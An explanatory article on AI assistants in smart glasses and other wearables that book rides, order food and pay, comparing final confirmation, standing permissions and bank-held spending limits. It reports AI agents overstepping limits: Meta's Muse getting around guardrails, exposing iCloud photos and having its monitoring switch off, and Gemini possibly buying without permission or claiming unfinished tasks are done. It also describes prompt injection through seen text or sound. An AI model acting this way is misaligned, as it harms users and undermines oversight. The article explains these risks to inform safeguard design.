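# AI assistants that act for the wearer of smart glasses and other wearable devices

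## How a wearable assistant turns what it senses into an action

A wearable assistant is an AI system that takes in sound, images or body signals from a worn device and responds to the wearer. The device is usually a pair of glasses, but it can also be a pendant, wristband, watch or earphones. Until recently, most of these assistants only answered questions. They could, for example, name a building or translate a menu aloud when the wearer looked at it. In 2026, several companies connected them to agents, which are AI systems that carry out steps in apps or services. With an agent, the wearer can order coffee, send a text message or book a car without taking out a phone.

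Smart glasses are either audio glasses, which answer only by sound through small speakers near the ear, or display glasses, which also show text or images in the lens. Most depend on a companion phone, a paired phone that runs the apps the assistant operates.

A wrong answer from a wearable assistant wastes a moment, but a wrong action can cost the wearer a fare or show a message to someone who should never have read it. People therefore disagree about who should authorise an action and when. Some want the user to approve each action just before it happens. Others would have the user grant permission in advance, within limits. A third group would let the assistant act on needs it works out by itself, and a fourth would keep such assistants away from accounts and payments altogether. Much of this disagreement depends on where the process between request and result can fail, which a single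 request can illustrate.

### One request, from the wake word to the car

A traveller in audio glasses stands outside a hotel with a bag in each hand and wants to say, "Get me a ride to the airport."

The traveller first has to wake the assistant. On Google's audio glasses, the wearer says "Hey Google" or taps the side of the frame, according to *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* by Izadi (2026), Google's head of headsets and glasses. Listening for a phrase all day would drain a small battery, so manufacturers give the job to a separate chip. The G1 glasses from Qwen, the AI assistant brand of the Chinese company Alibaba, use a low-power coprocessor for standby and voice wake-up and a main processor for heavier work, according to *定義“隨身超級助理”千問AI眼鏡AWE首發* (2026), a report on the launch by the Hong Kong news agency 中評社. The chip can miss the phrase in traffic noise, or react to a similar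 phrase from a television or a bystander, meaning a person near the wearer who has not agreed to be sensed or acted upon. The G1 has a bone-conduction microphone, which picks up the wearer's voice through the skull and helps to separate it from other voices. Tapping the frame avoids these listening errors, but this traveller has no free hand.

Next, the recording has to reach a model large enough to interpret it. The glasses do little of this work themselves. Samsung, which built the electronics for Google's pair, states in a press release reported in OKDIARIO's *Samsung confirma sus gafas inteligentes con Gemini* that the glasses pass part of the work to the connected phone. Services of this kind usually run the model in a data centre, so the request fails if the connection is lost. Meta's *How to use AI glasses*, a help page for the company's own glasses, lists wireless internet access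 as a requirement for the assistant, although the wearer can still take photos and use some voice controls without it.

The glasses may send a camera frame along with the wearer's words, but often only if the wearer asks them to. In *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, C. Scott Brown (2026) describes holding up an object during a half-hour trial of the finished glasses and asking what "this thing" was. Gemini, Google's AI model, replied that it did not know what he was looking at. Google's staff explained that he had to tell it to *look* at the object, because the company keeps the camera off until the wearer asks for it. Meta's glasses use the same cue and take a photo when a request begins "Hey Meta, look and..." The airport request works without a photo because the words contain enough information, but a traveller who held up a printed invitation and asked for "a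 ride to this address" would have the same problem as Brown.

Google also deliberately removes some information. Its glasses redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes a camera frame, according to company statements reported in ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini-Powered Smartglasses With Strict Privacy Features To Stop Misuse* (2026). Everything else in view still reaches Gemini, including any writing, and the microphones pick up loudspeakers as well as the wearer. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an AI system treats text, sound or images from a third party as instructions.

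Even when the assistant has the wearer's words right, it still has to work out which place "the airport" means, and in New York it could be any of three. Engineers call this step reference resolution, and it depends on what the system can find out about the wearer. Brown gives the example of a request to text "my wife", which Gemini can complete because it has access to personal information through the phone. Similarly, a flight confirmation in the wearer's email could identify the airport and even the terminal. Without one, the assistant must ask or guess. An old or misleading record is worse, because a booking for next week's flight from a different airport would lead the assistant to choose the wrong airport without asking.

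Finding the pickup point is a separate problem with its own sources of error. The phone supplies a position only if the wearer has allowed it to. For location-based questions on its glasses, Meta tells users to set location access for its app to "always allow", which cautious owners may well have refused. Satellite positions also drift among tall buildings, and the hotel may have a second entrance on another street. The Decoder's *Google positions Gemini as the "glue" for its new XR ecosystem* describes a Google demonstration with Uber that showed what a better-informed system could do. Display glasses established that the wearer was at an airport, guided them to the pickup point and identified the car's number plate.

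A language model by itself only produces output such as text, so it acts through a tool call, a structured message that names a function and supplies the values the function needs. Ordinary software then executes the call. Here the function might be "request ride", with values for the pickup point, destination, class of car and payment method. The model can choose the wrong function or invent a value that nobody supplied. Even a correctly formatted call can lose information. If the destination field contains only "JFK", the call doesn't indicate that LaGuardia was the alternative and the evidence was weak, so later software treats the guess the same way it would treat a certainty.

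The agent may send its tool call to an interface the ride company has made for other software, or it may have to open the ride app and work through its screens as a person would. Rokid, a Chinese maker of smart glasses, uses an interface made for software. Its agent interprets the request and passes it to a second agent, run by the ride service of Tencent, the owner of WeChat, using a standard for communication between agents called A2A. According to *乐奇 Rokid 携手腾讯出行服务上线行业首个 AI 眼镜原生打车服务*, a news item on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Tencent provides functions that Rokid can call for the whole trip: suggesting places, choosing pickup and drop-off points, finding nearby cars, comparing prices, placing the order, tracking it, and paying without a password.

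Google's assistant acts through the companion phone. Popular Science (2026) describes a demonstration from the company's May keynote in which the wearer gave one spoken command while walking past a café and the agent queued a coffee order in DoorDash on the phone, leaving only a confirmation tap. An agent that works through an app's own screens can run into the same problems as a human user. The app may have logged the user out, an update may have moved a button, or a notice about higher prices may cover the screen.

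The tap at the end of Google's demonstration is a confirmation, the wearer's explicit approval of one action just before it takes effect. It would be the traveller's last chance to notice the wrong airport. The protection it gives depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the wearer stops when asked to confirm. Wearers who are asked often tend to approve requests without reading them, and this approval fatigue lowers the catch rate.

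Finally, the glasses read out the result, perhaps the car's arrival time, make and number plate. The traveller may not hear it over a passing bus, or may forget the plate before the car arrives. A worse failure is when the software treats an unfinished order as complete and the glasses say a car is coming when none has been sent. Even a correct report can be out of date within a minute if the driver cancels.

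Small failure rates add up when an action depends on several stages. If a hypothetical booking passed through six stages, each of which worked 98% of the time and failed independently of the others, the booking would succeed about 89% of the time. This is why a product whose parts all test well can still disappoint in everyday use.

### Three ways an action can start

The traveller's request is a command. The wearer asks for one thing, and the assistant tries to do that thing.

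An action can also start from a standing permission, which is approval given once for a class of later actions. The traveller might have told the assistant in spring to book a car two hours before every flight in the calendar, and might have forgotten by autumn. A mandate is a standing permission with stated limits, such as a spending cap, that a payment system can check. If the mandate capped each trip at $80, the payment system would refuse a $140 fare regardless of what the model had concluded. Meta already offers a partial form of standing permission in Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026. The user must approve every purchase, but can let Muse do other tasks without asking and decide how long that permission lasts, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026).

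The last way an action can start is from an inferred need, which is a want that the assistant derives from sensor data without a request from the wearer. Someone who has just checked out of a hotel, is standing at the kerb with luggage and has a flight in three hours probably wants a car. Glasses with a camera and access to a calendar could gather all the facts needed to infer this.

Companies have begun to advertise assistants that offer help unprompted, though their examples stop well short of making a booking. The Decoder reports that Google's display glasses could show the next departures when the wearer walks into a railway station. Alibaba presented its newer N1 glasses in October as a move from waiting for requests to offering service, and IT之家's *阿里千问 N1 系列 AI 眼镜发布* (2026) lists automatic meeting notes and travel reminders among their functions. Meta's product page for Muse Charm,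 a pocket device for its agent, shows a screen that reports a price drop and offers to book a cheaper flight to Rome. This offer may not be unprompted, since the user may have asked Muse to watch the price. In the station and flight examples, the wearer receives information or a proposal and spends nothing until they agree.

The way an action starts does not determine whether the assistant asks the wearer to confirm it. The assistant can infer a need and then ask the wearer about it, as with the flight to Rome. A command can lead to payment without any confirmation. Tencent's list of functions for Rokid includes one-step ordering and payment without a password, so the wearer could in principle only have to say a destination.

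### Booking without the phone in hand

Someone booking a car on a phone types a destination, picks it from a list, sees a pin on a map and a price for each class of car, and presses a button. Each step is also a chance to catch a mistake. The wearer of audio glasses skips these steps, which changes three things.

A wearable assistant senses its context instead of having the user type it. A user who types a destination states it directly and can see any typing error on the screen. When software works out the destination from a position, a calendar and a few spoken words, the result is an estimate, and the user has no particular reason to suspect a mistake they did not make. Sensing also picks up material the user would not have typed, such as other people's voices and the text on a passing van.

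Glasses without a display also have to read the details aloud. A phone shows the price, route and car together, but speech delivers them one after another. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a forty-word summary of the booking takes sixteen seconds. Designers will want to shorten it, and the wearer cannot check whatever they leave out. Display glasses partly solve this problem. Rokid argues that without them, passengers keep looking down at the phone for the car's position, plate and arrival time. But even Rokid wants the phone to handle complex confirmations, payment and anything that goes wrong, and IT之家 calls the phone the safer fallback for payments, changed destinations and cancellations.

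The wearer's attention is also elsewhere while the assistant works. This is the selling point, and in Google's demonstration the customer kept walking throughout. Engadget's *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses* (2026) explains, under a subheading about booking a flight while jogging, that Muse on glasses will work in the background and check in with the wearer when it has finished. A jogger can give an instruction, but it is much less clear whether they will notice that the return flight leaves a day late. Engadget also doubts that the glasses add much convenience, since an agent that works unsupervised needs the user only briefly at the start, and taking out a phone for that is not much trouble. This objection has some merit for a flight, which can wait until the run is over, but less for a traveller with both hands full or a blind user for whom a touchscreen is an obstacle.

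### Earlier attempts, and what is on sale in December 2026

In 2016 Apple made it possible to book a car by voice on the iPhone by opening Siri, its voice assistant, to ride-hailing apps. Siri accepted only a fixed set of predefined request types, so users had to go back to the app for anything else. Two start-ups later tried to replace the phone. Humane sold the AI Pin, a badge with a camera and its own mobile connection, and Rabbit sold the R1, a small handheld device that was supposed to operate services such as Uber for its owner. According to Popular Science, reviewers called the R1 half-finished, and Humane sold the Pin to HP in February 2025 and its servers shut down within weeks. Both start-ups had asked customers to buy and carry an extra device, and had to connect it to services one at a time, while the customer's phone already held the apps, accounts and saved cards. Google's plan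 uses the ones already on the phone. Popular Science also observed in May that Meta's Ray-Ban glasses had survived partly because they did not try to be an agent, though Meta has since abandoned that limit.

Google's audio glasses are the closest product on the American market to the scene outside the hotel. Google opened preorders on 12 November, as Izadi (2026) announced in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*. Sales begin on 10 December in the United States and South Korea, from $395, according to IBTimes Australia's *Google and Samsung Open Preorders for Gemini Smart Glasses From $395*. In May, Izadi had promised Uber rides by voice through the phone's apps, but these may not be available on the first day. India TV's *Google Intelligent Eyewear launched with Gemini AI* covers launch features including grocery lists, reminders, calls, texts and directions, but does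 not mention rides. Brown reports asking questions and taking pictures, and says the wearer can also ask the glasses to send texts and dim the lights, both modest actions.

The choice of phone may also affect what the assistant can do. India TV lists recent Pixel, Samsung and Apple phones as compatible, while IBTimes Australia repeats a TechTimes report that the full Gemini experience requires a Samsung Galaxy. Being listed as compatible doesn't show that a phone supports every action, because answering a question needs only a connection, while operating another company's app needs support from the phone's operating system.

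Meta said at its Connect event on 23 September that Muse would reach its glasses in "the coming months", and by 3 December it was in beta on them, according to CNA's *Meta starts selling $299 Muse Charm AI device*. In November, Meta also began to release Muse for the Apple Watch and some Android watches, Kumari reports in *Meta's personal AI assistant Muse arrives on Apple, Android smartwatches*. She lists Walmart, Instacart and Expedia among the services that Muse connects to directly. Her list includes no ride company, but Engadget notes that Muse can also use the web and make phone calls, so wearers could still order a car indirectly.

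Unlike wearables that rely on a phone to do the work, Muse Charm, on sale since 3 December for $299, works independently. The owner presses a button and says or shows what needs doing, and the device sends the request over its own 5G connection, according to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026). Owners need a smartphone only for the initial setup, according to Qazinform's *Meta starts selling keychain with Muse AI assistant*. The button contains a fingerprint sensor, so a bystander can't activate the device by shouting a wake word, and a two-inch screen can show details that audio glasses cannot. The general design resembles the AI Pin's, but millions of people already use the agent behind Muse Charm.

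*Apple's 2027 Glasses Would Put Siri in Charge of Service Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 15 November that Apple is developing glasses for 2027. The glasses could let users request rides, reserve tables and order coffee through Siri, with the service apps running on a paired iPhone. Apple has not announced the glasses, and its plans may change.

Chinese companies say they are further along. Rokid and Tencent announced on 16 October that a wearer of Rokid glasses need only name a destination for the system to call a car, place the order and pay. IT之家 relays the company's account and reports no trial of its own, so how often the sequence works is unknown. Rokid calls the service the industry's first to be native to AI glasses. But when Alibaba's Qwen G1 went on sale earlier, on 8 March, the head of Qwen's hardware business said wearers would be able to order takeaway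 food, hotels and rides from the end of that month, according to *阿里千問 AI 眼鏡 萬元有找 接入 App 可點外賣、訂飯店* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Either Alibaba's ride function came late or Rokid is using "native" in a narrow sense.

The evidence for payments is firmer and goes back further. In 2025 the payment network Alipay+ and the manufacturer Meizu completed a purchase in Hong Kong through a pair of smart glasses. TechRadar's *This futuristic eyewear lets you pay with a glance* reported that their system accepts a voice command or a scan of a payment code and checks the speaker's voiceprint. By March 2026 Alibaba was presenting the G1 as a way to reorder a coffee by voice on the way to work, or to pay at a car park exit by looking at the code. Its N1 glasses, out since October, take shopping and payment tasks by voice, and the more expensive N1 Pro can scan the wearer's iris to confirm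 a payment, according to 聯合新聞網's *阿里千問推新款AI眼鏡* (2026). An iris scan establishes who is paying but not whether they understand what they are paying for.

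## The case for a final confirmation by the user

The main reason to require the wearer to confirm an action the assistant has prepared is that only the wearer knows what they meant, such as whether "the airport" was JFK or LaGuardia.

Software can check without the wearer's help that a destination exists, the card is valid and the fare is normal for the distance. A ride to the wrong airport passes all of these checks, but a wearer who knows where they are flying from can spot the mistake by reading one word. Wearers are the best authority on what they meant, though they can be wrong about the facts. A wearer who misremembers the airport will confidently approve the wrong booking, and in that case the flight confirmation in their email is the better guide.

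The check is also more useful when it comes last. A misheard word, an old calendar entry and a wrongly pressed button can all put the same error on the order screen, and the wearer can reject it without knowing the cause. In the hypothetical booking with six stages that each worked 98% of the time, about 11 bookings in 100 went wrong. If all 11 would have sent a car to the wrong place, and the wearer caught 80% of them when asked, about two would get through. Without the check, each stage would have to work about 99.6% of the time to do as well. An earlier check would help less, since a traveller who approves "a ride to JFK" at the start cannot catch the agent's later choice of the wrong hotel entrance.

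A final confirmation also helps establish who is responsible. If the traveller saw the destination and approved it, it is fairly clear who made the decision. If nobody approved it, the traveller, the maker of the assistant and the ride company can each blame one of the others. Google makes users responsible for what its assistant does in their apps, and that position is easier to defend when the user had a chance to refuse. But an approval only settles responsibility for what the user was shown, so a traveller who saw the destination but not the fare hasn't agreed to the fare.

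On a phone, the final confirmation takes the user very little effort. Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a page in the company's online shop, lists chores that Gemini takes over, such as typing a destination into a ride app, scrolling through past orders and rebuilding the same grocery list. The user still has to review the result and tap once. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* plays down the saving because, after two decades of app design, most people call an Uber without much thought. That criticism is fair for booking rides on a phone, but weaker for glasses.

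### How Google applies the rule

Google has built final confirmation by the user into screen automation, a Gemini feature announced for phones in February 2026 that operates apps on the user's behalf. The glasses pass such tasks to the companion phone, so Google's rules for the phone are the best available guide to what happens when a wearer asks the assistant to order a coffee.

Google states in *Android's Agentic Future*, its account of the security principles behind the system, that a task begins only when the user asks for it. This rule is stricter than requiring only a final confirmation, which would let an assistant work out that the traveller needs a car and fill in the booking unprompted, as long as it left the last tap to the traveller. The rule applies to app automation, but other features on Google's phones do offer unprompted suggestions, which the user can tap or ignore.

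Before starting a task, Gemini may ask for missing details and, if needed, present a plan for the user to review, according to Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. A user who sees the wrong airport in the plan can type or say what should change. Reviewing the plan lets the user catch a misunderstanding before Gemini acts on it, but not a mistake Gemini makes later, such as pressing the wrong button.

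Next, Gemini opens the ride app in a virtual window, a separate screen on the phone that the user doesn't see unless they choose to. Li explains in *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*, a launch report for the technology site 9to5Google, that Gemini enters the location, picks a type of ride and sets the pickup time there, while Google's servers process what is on the virtual screen. Gemini can reach only the apps the user allows. If the agent makes a mistake, the window keeps it out of the user's photos or banking app, but does less to limit damage inside the ride app, which may hold a saved card, a list of addresses and a chat with the driver.

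The user can open the window and watch Gemini scroll, tap and type as it works. Short descriptions explain the current step, and buttons let the user stop the task or take it over. If the user goes back to another app, a small notice stays at the top of the screen, and the user can't dismiss it.

Google's help page describes two safeguards for steps where it isn't enough for the user to watch Gemini work. Gemini either asks for approval and then carries out the step itself, or pauses while the user takes control of the app and does the step by hand.

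| Step in the app | Google's safeguard |
|---|---|
| Entering a password or payment details | User takes control |
| Signing in | User takes control |
| Creating an account | User takes control |
| Finalising a transaction | User takes control |
| Sending a message, for example to the driver | User confirms, Gemini acts |
| Changing details such as the delivery address | User confirms, Gemini acts |

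Having the user take control gives stronger protection than having Gemini ask for confirmation, because the user must perform the step themselves. It also keeps passwords and card numbers out of the conversation with Gemini, where Google tells users never to enter them. When Gemini has written a message to the driver, it could send it without asking, so the safeguard works only if Gemini stops to ask first.

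The user also has a general setting that controls whether Gemini may operate apps at all, with the choices "always allow", "ask every time" and "do not allow". Someone who picks "always allow" lets Gemini prepare an order without asking first, but Google still expects them to finish the order themselves.

The screen automation setting also doesn't cover everything Gemini can do. If a service is available as what Google calls a connected app, Gemini uses that connection instead of the app's screens. Connected apps have their own settings and keep working when screen automation is off, so Gemini may still be able to act through them after a user chooses "do not allow".

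### Whether the assistant asks when it should

Google varies in how firmly it promises a final confirmation. On its shop page, it says that Gemini never spends money or finalises a booking before the user taps to confirm. In describing its security principles, it says only that it designed Gemini to require confirmation before purchases. It is most cautious on its help page, where it writes that Gemini "may" pause for the user to take control and "aims" to ask before certain actions, and warns that Gemini could complete a purchase without permission.

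The help page is probably the best description of how the system behaves, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults. The warning also makes technical sense, because Gemini works in the ordinary app and can tap the order button like any other. Unless other software blocks that tap, the user relies on the model to recognise the button and not tap it.

Google also describes the opposite error, in which Gemini asks the user to take over a step it could normally do. Google gives no rate for either error, so nobody outside the company can judge how much the rule protects the user. Engadget reports that Google says it spent five months tuning the agent to work through popular apps, but that is little evidence of how well the agent works.

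The missing number matters because a confirmation can fail in two ways. The assistant may not ask, or the wearer may approve a mistake. If *a* is the share of wrong actions about which the assistant asks, and *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the user stops is

*a* × *c*.

In a hypothetical case where an assistant asks for confirmation before 95% of its wrong actions and the user catches 80% of the mistakes they are asked about, confirmation stops 76% of wrong actions. Having the assistant ask about everything would raise the first figure, but it would also add requests about correct actions, and the resulting approval fatigue may lower the second. A useful measurement would have to report both how often the assistant fails to ask and how often it asks unnecessarily, preferably on the same set of tasks, because either rate alone would be easy to improve at the expense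 of the other.

### The last step on Google's glasses

On the phone, Gemini prompts the user to complete the last step by opening the app and pressing the buy or order button, Li reports. Google's announcement of the feature, *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), includes an image of the notification a user receives when a meal is ready to order. It is headed "Finish up your task" and has a button that opens DoorDash.

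Google has been vaguer about the glasses. In May, Izadi wrote that the wearer would only have to give "the final order confirmation" for the DoorDash coffee order, but he didn't explain how. *Google's Android XR smart glasses hope to succeed* (2026), Popular Science's report of the demonstration, mentions a tap but not which device the wearer taps.

The user could conceivably confirm a purchase on the glasses themselves. Google's design guidance for developers says that a tap on the touchpad of audio glasses can mean play, pause or confirm. This is a general rule for apps, though, and the guidance doesn't connect it to purchases. Brown, who tried the finished glasses, says a single tap plays or pauses media. He lists a gesture for stopping Gemini (tap, hold and swipe backward) but none for approving an order.

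The wearer of audio glasses probably has to take out the phone to finalise a transaction. The user takes control for that step, which means operating an app's screen, and audio glasses can't show one. If a spoken "yes" were enough, Gemini would have to press the order button itself, and Google would be using the weaker of its two safeguards for payments. Google's descriptions of screen automation don't mention such an option. A ride booked through a connected app might be finalised differently, because Gemini doesn't use the app's screens in that case.

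Buyers will be able to test this once the glasses reach shops, but they may find little to confirm at first. One of Google's launch examples, reported in Tom's Guide's *Google and Samsung’s AI glasses just launched starting at $449*, is checking the status of an Uber, which spends no money. Google offers screen automation only on Android, and its help page limits it further to a few recent Pixel and Samsung models, so iPhone owners will need another way to order coffee through the glasses.

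To confirm the booking, the traveller outside the hotel has to put down a bag, find the phone, read the details and press a button. This is still less work than making the whole booking by hand, and it lets the traveller see the airport, route and fare together. But the glasses were supposed to be most useful to people whose hands are full, and the rule requires them to free a hand.

### Watching a task with the phone in a pocket

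Google's help page calls monitoring tasks "the most important way to protect against risk" during screen automation, which places it above the final tap. The page also tells users to be especially watchful when a mistake could cause a problem. But Google markets its glasses on the promise that the phone can stay in a pocket.

The tension between leaving an assistant to work and supervising it predates smart glasses. In its February announcement, Google promised that Gemini would work in the background while people used their phones for other things, but a footnote added: "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed." Phone users can do both to some extent, because a notice at the top of the screen shows that Gemini is still working, and they can check on it with a glance and a tap. When the phone is in a pocket, the wearer sees neither the notice nor the virtual window.

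Google has given only a partial answer. In *Android’s Agentic Future*, it writes that its principles, including visibility into what the assistant is doing, apply across different kinds of device. But the two ways it describes of watching an app task, a window and a notification, both need a screen. Google also plans a record of which assistants were active and which apps they used in the past 24 hours. This would help a wearer work out what went wrong, but only afterwards.

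A final confirmation deals well with one kind of error that Google lists on its help page, but not with others. This limits the argument one could make on Google's behalf that nobody needs to watch a task if everything important waits for the user at the end. If Gemini puts three coffees in the cart instead of one, the wearer can see the mistake on the order screen. But if Gemini places the order without permission, the final check never happens. If it messages the driver without asking, the message has already arrived by the time the wearer looks at the phone. And if it reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't, there may be nothing on the screen to approve. A user who was watching would have had some chance of catching each of these errors.

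Spoken updates might narrow the gap. *Google Gemini and DoorDash Partner to Order Food on Pixel 10* (Perishable News, 2026) reports that Gemini on phones already prompts the user when a DoorDash order needs a decision or an item is out of stock. Glasses could read such a prompt aloud. But Gemini sends a prompt only when it has detected a problem, and users also need monitoring to catch the mistakes it hasn't detected, such as a tap on the wrong saved address.

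Google's advice suggests a workable compromise, which is to supervise some tasks more closely than others. A wearer could reasonably leave the phone alone while Gemini prepares a coffee order, because the worst likely result is a wrong drink, which the wearer can see on the order screen. For a flight, the wearer would do better to take the phone out and watch. The wearer still needs the phone for the tasks where supervision matters most, because glasses without a display are poorly suited to supervising them.

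The main objection to requiring a final confirmation is that it takes away much of the convenience the wearer paid for, especially for repeated actions. Someone who orders the same coffee from the same café at the same price every morning tells the assistant almost nothing new by approving the fortieth order, but still has to reach for the phone to do it.

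## The case for permission given in advance, within limits

Someone who orders the same coffee every morning could give the assistant permission once for any order from that café up to $7, and leave their phone in their pocket after that. Supporters of standing permissions think this suits a wearable assistant better than confirming every purchase, because people delegate tasks so they can stop thinking about them.

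A manager who gives an employee a company card with a $500 limit doesn't want a call about every box of paper. If the employee called anyway, the manager would develop approval fatigue and start saying yes without thinking, so the calls would protect nobody. Meta's executives acknowledged the same risk for its agent in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

Many people already let payments go out unsupervised. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) gives the example of Direct Debit, the British system through which companies collect bills from a customer's bank account. GoCardless sells Direct Debit services, so it has an interest in the comparison. The comparison is also imperfect, because a gas company works out the amount from a meter, whereas an assistant may have to choose what to buy.

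A standing permission also lets the wearer decide at a better time. The traveller outside the hotel has a bag in each hand and can't easily study a fare, but at home the evening before, they had a phone, a quiet room and time to decide how much a ride should cost. The drawback is that they didn't yet know the next day's fare, so the limit had to be a guess about what would be reasonable.

Finally, a limit enforced by software doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A confirmation fails if the wearer is tired or crossing a road, but an $80 spending cap works the same way regardless. The check must happen outside the model, because a user who simply tells the assistant never to spend more than $80 is relying on the model to remember the instruction and not be persuaded to ignore it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry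 body, points companies that deploy agents towards deterministic controls, which always give the same result for the same input. Meta's guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, similarly restricts what an agent can do until research makes models more robust.

### How Meta limits what Muse can do

Muse is the most detailed example of these ideas in a product that works with wearables, although Meta does not let it spend money unasked. Each user's agent runs in Meta's cloud on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A second program, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but is separated from Muse at the system level. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet.

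Suppose the traveller's flight is late and Muse drafts an email to warn a colleague. When Muse tries to send it, Sentinel checks the action against the permissions the traveller has granted. Sentinel can then allow the email, block it or refer it to the traveller, as Axios explains. If the traveller has allowed Muse to read email but not send it, Muse can't send the message on its own, even if a prompt injection makes it try.

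When Sentinel refers an action, the user gets a card with buttons to accept or reject it. Meta's designers didn't think conversation was reliable enough for this step, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade site that summarised the company's design document. The request also bypasses Muse's model, which makes it harder for a prompt injection to disguise what the user is approving.

Users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. The traveller might let Muse change one restaurant booking or manage the calendar until Friday. Permission for a single transaction is much the same as a confirmation. Meta says each approval covers only what the user approved.

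Meta designed Muse to browse without asking and stop only before irreversible steps, to avoid approval fatigue, PPC Land reports. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta also recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions in its guidance for Muse Wonder, a newer family of models it plans to bring to Muse. A supporter of standing permissions could reply that the size of the possible loss matters too. A coffee can't be returned, but a wrong one costs only a few dollars, and stopping to confirm it uses up attention the user may need when approving a flight.

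Meta also hides passwords from the agent. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* reports that Muse works with stand-ins, and a separate program inserts the real credentials only as a request leaves the machine. A model that has never seen a password can't reveal it to a scammer, but an agent logged in to a shop can still misuse the account without seeing the password. Anyone who can read a person's inbox can also often reset their other passwords. Meta says Muse ignores password-reset links and one-time codes, which would help prevent this and may be intended to.

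Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payment company Stripe that generates a card number for one purchase. If the shop later leaks the number, a thief can't use it. But a single-use number doesn't help if Muse buys the wrong thing, and Meta's launch announcement doesn't mention a spending limit.

Muse also keeps an audit trail that shows what it has done, what it plans to do next and which permissions the user has approved. A user who checks the plans in time can cancel a mistake before it happens. The record of past actions helps the user trace an error and withdraw the permission that allowed it. Both require the user to look, so they supplement the enforced limits but can't replace them.

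There is already some evidence that the limits don't always hold. AI Central, citing Reuters, reports that Meta employees testing Muse around its launch saw it get around guardrails and expose personal iCloud photos, and that monitoring switched itself off without explanation. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* reports that someone revealed a security flaw on 21 September, 13 days after the launch, and that Meta then patched it. These incidents don't show how often Sentinel fails, but they do show that the argument for software limits depends on how well a company builds them, which users have little means of checking.

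Even when Sentinel works perfectly, Muse can still put the wrong information in a message it is allowed to send. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* describes one example, reported by Reuters, in which Muse sent a message containing random bank account balances. Permission to send messages would have covered sending this one, and only a check of its contents could have caught the mistake.

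### A spending limit held by the bank

A bank can enforce a spending limit without trusting the company that makes the assistant. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, runs a sandbox where companies test new products with its support. In a 2026 trial there, an AI agent bought nine pizzas from Papa John's and paid from a customer's Lloyds Bank account through the payment company TrueLayer.

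In Papa John's trial of payments by an AI agent, the customer first linked a bank account to a Papa John's account and set up a mandate in the bank's app. The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank* explains that the bank checks every payment the agent starts against the customer's limits and declines any that exceed them. The limits in the trial were a maximum for each transaction and another for the month. The agent never received the customer's banking password, and the customer could cancel the mandate through the bank or the merchant.

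The trial used variable recurring payments, an existing kind of payment that lets a payment provider take different amounts from an account repeatedly under one permission, as Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026) describes. TrueLayer's *Payment choice, not cards by default* lists three limits that a bank can hold under such a permission: the value of one payment, the total over a period and how long the permission lasts.

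The trial was a limited test of delegation. The agent belonged to Papa John's, so it could not choose the shop. According to TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*, it asked about the occasion and the customers' dietary needs and suggested what to buy, but the group confirmed the order before the agent paid. The customers therefore used both a mandate and a final confirmation. One successful order shows that an agent can pay through such a mandate, but not what happens when an agent tries to overspend or chooses the food while the customer is away.

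TrueLayer's claim to be first covers only payment to a retailer. GoCardless (2026) had already announced Britain's first bank payment through an AI agent in September, a donation to the food bank charity Trussell.

British rules make it difficult to go further. In *The three levels of agentic autonomy*, published in August, TrueLayer's Hilali (2026) gave the example of a couple who let an agent spend up to £2,000 on wedding flowers, stationery and other items, with at most £500 going to any one merchant. She wrote that this wasn't yet possible because each mandate covers only one merchant, and an agent comparing florists needs a mandate that covers several. A wearer could therefore set a limit for one ride company but couldn't have the assistant book the cheapest car from any of three. GoCardless reports that an FCA review found that the payment rules assume a human approves each transaction.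 The government plans to consult on new rules.

Demand is uncertain too, because people may want limits on an AI agent without wanting to use one. Hilali cites a survey in which 76% of consumers considered it important to set strict boundaries, such as spending limits, before an agent acts. In a YouGov survey of 2,184 people for GoCardless (2026), only 13% of British adults said they were likely to let AI make a payment for them in the next 12 months.

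### What the Agent Payments Protocol adds

An agent that types card details into a shop's website looks much like a spam bot, as one commentator quoted by PPC Land observed. The shop can't tell whether a customer sent it. The bank can't check what the customer asked for, because an ordinary card payment contains no evidence of it.

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to supply that evidence. Under the protocol, the user approves a purchase with a digital signature, which a device creates with a secret key. Others can check the signature without the key, and the check fails if anyone alters the signed document.

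When the user is present, the agent finds a product and the shop draws up a cart with the items, price and delivery details. The shop signs the cart to commit to those terms. The user then reviews the cart on a trusted screen and signs it too. Google calls the signed cart a cart mandate, although it works as a confirmation.

A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate beforehand. It describes the request in ordinary language and can name permitted shops and an expiry time. Someone who wants concert tickets might sign a request for two seats at up to $150 each, valid until the end of the week. If suitable tickets appear, the agent can buy them without asking the user again. A shop that isn't sure its offer fits the request can still ask the user to confirm.

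The protocol also has a payment mandate, a shorter record for the card network and the bank that issued the card. It shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present, so the bank can check purchases more strictly when the user was absent.

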